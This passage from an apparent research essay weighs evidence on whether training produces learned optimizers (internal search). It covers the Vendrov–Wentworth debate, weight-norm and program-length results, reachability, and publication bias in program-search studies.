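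Vendrov's account makes an exception for domains without shortcuts, and the Sokoban and graph-search networks fall under it. Leela, the chess network, is harder for his account to explain, because it looks ahead in some positions even though chess is full of useful regularities and the network has a fixed budget of 15 layers. In the comments on his own post, Vendrov considered AlphaZero, a similar chess and Go program, without its tree search. He expected that its network was not searching, but was unsure because it had been trained to imitate a search. A researcher who co-wrote *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* had suspected in 2019 that the same network did some searching. The later work on Leela is modest evidence for that suspicion, although Leela was also trained to imitate a search.

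Commenters on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* also argued about whether heuristics alone could be enough. One said that a large collection of heuristics could reach any level of performance, and that a network that had learned tree search might stop using it if researchers made the network larger. Another replied with a game in which players take turns adding A or B to a string. After each turn, the game replaces the string with a scrambled code that has no visible relation to it. After ten turns, the first bit of the code decides who wins. No rule of thumb is likely to help, so a player has to work through the 1,024 possible sequences. The first commenter agreed and limited the claim to realistic tasks, but could not say exactly which ones.

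### General ways of making heuristics

Wentworth replied to Vendrov that comparing complete plans one by one is inefficient, and that training could find better forms of search. An efficient search needs heuristics. It would no longer be compact if it had to store a different heuristic for every goal, but general methods can produce them. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains and use its solution as a guide. The straight-line distances used in A* come from this method.

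Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a crowded calendar should start by finding a free time slot, whether they are planning a meeting or a trip to the movies. A search also often breaks a problem into smaller ones, and a search process that accepts any goal can call itself on each part.

Vendrov called the existence of general heuristic-makers a strong argument for expecting inner optimizers that resemble A*. He accepted the point about smaller problems only for recurrent networks, which can run the same layers repeatedly, and noted that the popular transformers of 2022 were not recurrent. He still rejected the compression argument.

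The cases give Wentworth limited support. None of the evolved programs produced new heuristics for itself while running. Evolution had produced the Go formulas and the Reversi scoring functions in advance. The planning heuristic that measured distances on a map comes closer, since finding a distance is an easier version of the planner's problem, but a language model wrote it. The Sokoban network fits Vendrov's qualification because it is recurrent and reuses the same weights in every round. Transformers can now repeat their computation too, by writing out their reasoning, so that qualification excludes much less than it did in 2022.

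### Parameter volume and weight norms

The remaining disagreement is about what kind of simplicity training favors. Wentworth argues that training is more likely to find a program that depends on fewer of a network's weights, because the other weights can take any value and so a larger volume of settings produces that program. For example, if each weight that matters has to fall within a particular tenth of its range, a program that depends on 10 weights takes up one part in 10¹⁰ of all possible settings, and one that depends on 20 takes up one part in 10²⁰.

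Vendrov answered that training with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, finds networks with a small weight norm. This norm measures the overall size of the weights, which need not match the length of a program. He added that if most weights were free to vary, researchers should have been able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice, performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that having even half the directions free would make a solution very easy to find. Free directions may also involve several weights at once. If only the sum of two weights matters, one can rise while the other falls by the same amount, even though the network uses both.

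Vendrov said it would be a crux for him if small norms and short programs turned out to be roughly equivalent. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a result of this kind. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program for some function. Let *S* be the smallest possible sum of squared weights in a network that computes it, measured in units of the smallest nonzero weight squared. Then, for long programs,

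*S* ≈ *K* / log₂ *K*

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *K* grows. If the shortest program has a million bits, *S* is about 50,000. At two million bits it is about 96,000, so the norm rises nearly in proportion to the length.

The theorem partly supports Wentworth's side, but its scope is limited. It applies to looped networks, which run the same layers as many times as they need and have unlimited memory. Its measure of program length ignores running time, which was Vendrov's main complaint. It also describes only the network with the smallest norm, which gradient descent may never reach. Musat's preliminary work suggests that the wider distribution of weight settings does not favor short programs in the same way, so the theorem doesn't support the argument from volume.

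For networks that don't loop, a result by Jacot that Musat describes may be more relevant. It relates the norm to the size of a circuit, a fixed layout of simple logical operations. A program can describe a loop once and run it a thousand times, but a circuit needs separate parts for each round. A small norm would then favor short programs in a looped network and calculations with few operations in one without loops. If so, Wentworth and Vendrov could each be right about a different kind of network.

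*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested whether volume explains why trained networks do well on new data. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, and classified small images. The paper estimated how accurate a typical setting of the weights that got every training image right would be on new images, and compared this with the accuracy from gradient training. As the training set grew from 30 images to 600, the advantage of gradient training generally shrank. With more data, accuracy on new images seems to depend more on the volume of good solutions and less on the path training takes. But classifying images requires little search, so the experiment can't show whether search programs take up a large volume.

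The wider theory is also unsettled. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations of why large networks generalize and finds that they all rely on a preference for simpler models. Classical theory proves a link between generalization and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but the newer explanations concern the simplicity of individual models, for which the survey finds no such proof.

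### Reachability, memory and run time

Training may never find a program, even one that is short, efficient and accurate. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that much of an optimization algorithm might have to be present before it improves the score at all. To add this to their model, suppose any inner optimization takes 300 bits before it does anything, so that *f*(*x*) = 300 + 10*x*². With 100 situations and *x* = 5, each situation now gets 9.5 bits, less than the 10 it would get with no inner optimization. Inner optimization helps only when there are about 110 situations or more. Gradient descent may fail to find it even then, since the benefit appears only once the 300 bits are in place.

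Many of the cases support the argument about reachability. Moraglio and colleagues made recursive programs easier to evolve by giving credit to their parts, and transformers learned to follow long chains in graphs only when easier problems or written steps led up to them. But reachability can't fully explain the lack of search, because OOPS and DreamCoder don't need a path of gradual improvements, and neither produced a planner. On their tasks, shorter programs that didn't search were enough.

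Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory to favor learned optimizers, because a system that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a calculation. The Sokoban results fit this well, since the network with memory did better. Written reasoning gives language models a similar advantage. Memory isn't enough to produce search, though. Andre's agents used theirs to store a map and probably followed it without comparing routes.

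Penalties on running time should have the opposite effect, because they favor heuristics worked out in advance, during training. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjecture that neither the smallest circuit for a problem nor the one with the fewest sequential steps is ever a learned optimizer. The mate solvers don't refute this, since nobody knows whether they are anywhere near the smallest possible programs, but they do show that a search can survive a moderate penalty.

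Training can also move the results of a search into a network's weights. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the moves that its slow tree search would choose. The improved network then made the next round of tree search stronger. The paper finds that absorbing written reasoning in this way can reduce the compute needed to run a model and make it possible to learn tasks that are hard to learn directly. The finished network might contain only good heuristics and no search, but the chess network suggests that some look-ahead can also develop inside a network.

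### How evolved programs differ from trained networks

Search is easier to find in a network than in a program for several reasons. An edit to a program either adds an instruction or doesn't, and one wrong edit can ruin the program, while gradient descent can strengthen a useful connection slightly and keep going. For example, a Sokoban network that extends paths by only one square can already help with a box next to its target, and a small increase in the same weights lets the paths reach further. There is no obvious way for a recursive program without its base case to be partly useful and improve gradually like this.

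Networks also get far more training and have far more capacity. Each run that evolved mate solvers covered at most 15,000 programs. AutoML-Zero was an exception, with trillions of programs, but most of them were tiny. GPT-3, now an old model, has 175 billion weights, which is plenty of room for a planner if training favors one.

Language models can also learn search from their training text, where people often write about comparing options. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system that can reason about how people optimize could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. A reader of the blog version objected that being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesize. The objection is weaker for language models because written plans are text, which is also what the models produce, so a model that can continue someone's plan can also write its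 own.

Other differences make search less likely in networks. Large capacity can also work against search, because a large network can store many heuristics and has less need to compress them. Limits on program size kept most evolved programs from storing so many. Researchers also chose the primitives in genetic programming by hand, often with the solution in mind, whereas ordinary networks have no built-in operation for trying every move and keeping the best.

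*Searching for Search* points out that if an algorithm uses the same subroutine several times in a row, a transformer must learn a separate copy for each use, in different layers. Recursion and repeated evaluation therefore take more parameters. Parallel repetition is less of an obstacle, because a transformer applies the same weights to every token. The graph-search network relied on this parallel reuse, and written reasoning avoids the problem altogether.

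These differences suggest that gradual, parallel forms of search are easier for gradient descent to find, and that the compact recursive procedures programmers usually write are harder. No single correction to the program-search results would account for all these differences.

### What researchers published and what they looked for

Successful experiments are more likely to be published than failed ones, and some published results were themselves picked from several runs. Hauptman and Sipper's position counts, for example, come from the best program of more than 20 runs. Some researchers, including O'Neill and colleagues and Whigham and McKay, published their failures. But there must be other attempts to evolve search or recursion that nobody wrote up, so the published successes probably make these programs look easier to find than they are.

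Another gap in the record has the opposite effect. Few researchers were looking for search that arose without being requested. In 2007, Hauptman and Sipper found little earlier work on evolving search algorithms of any kind. Most experiments measured how well the programs performed, and researchers had no particular reason to check whether a good program compared alternatives internally. Checking would also have been difficult for large programs, such as the mate solvers.

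Studies of networks can also miss search by testing for it too narrowly. *Searching for Search* warns that researchers may have a broad idea, such as that a network considers several candidates, but test only whether a simple probe can read those candidates in one particular form. A negative result is then only weak evidence against the broad idea. The researchers who studied the Sokoban network, for example, first concluded that it probably didn't search and later changed their minds.

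### How much weight the record can bear

Program search has produced few planners, but this would be unsurprising even if large networks often learned to plan. Most of the tasks didn't need a planner, and budgets were usually small. The languages often had no way to try out an action, and few people checked for search that nobody had requested.

The thin record should only slightly change anyone's view of whether training commonly produces learned optimizers in large networks. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, and would expect a record this thin with probability 80% if it does and 95% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the record lowers their estimate to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46%. The 80% and 95% are invented, but they would have to be much further apart to make a large difference.

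The successes need the same caution, because a mate solver built from search primitives is weak evidence about what a network will learn without them. The most informative experiments are ones in which search clearly helps, the system can represent it, and nobody has supplied the comparison. The Sokoban network is a positive result of this kind. A similar experiment had a negative result: transformers trained directly on chains of six or more steps never beat guessing, although a few lines of ordinary code can do the task.
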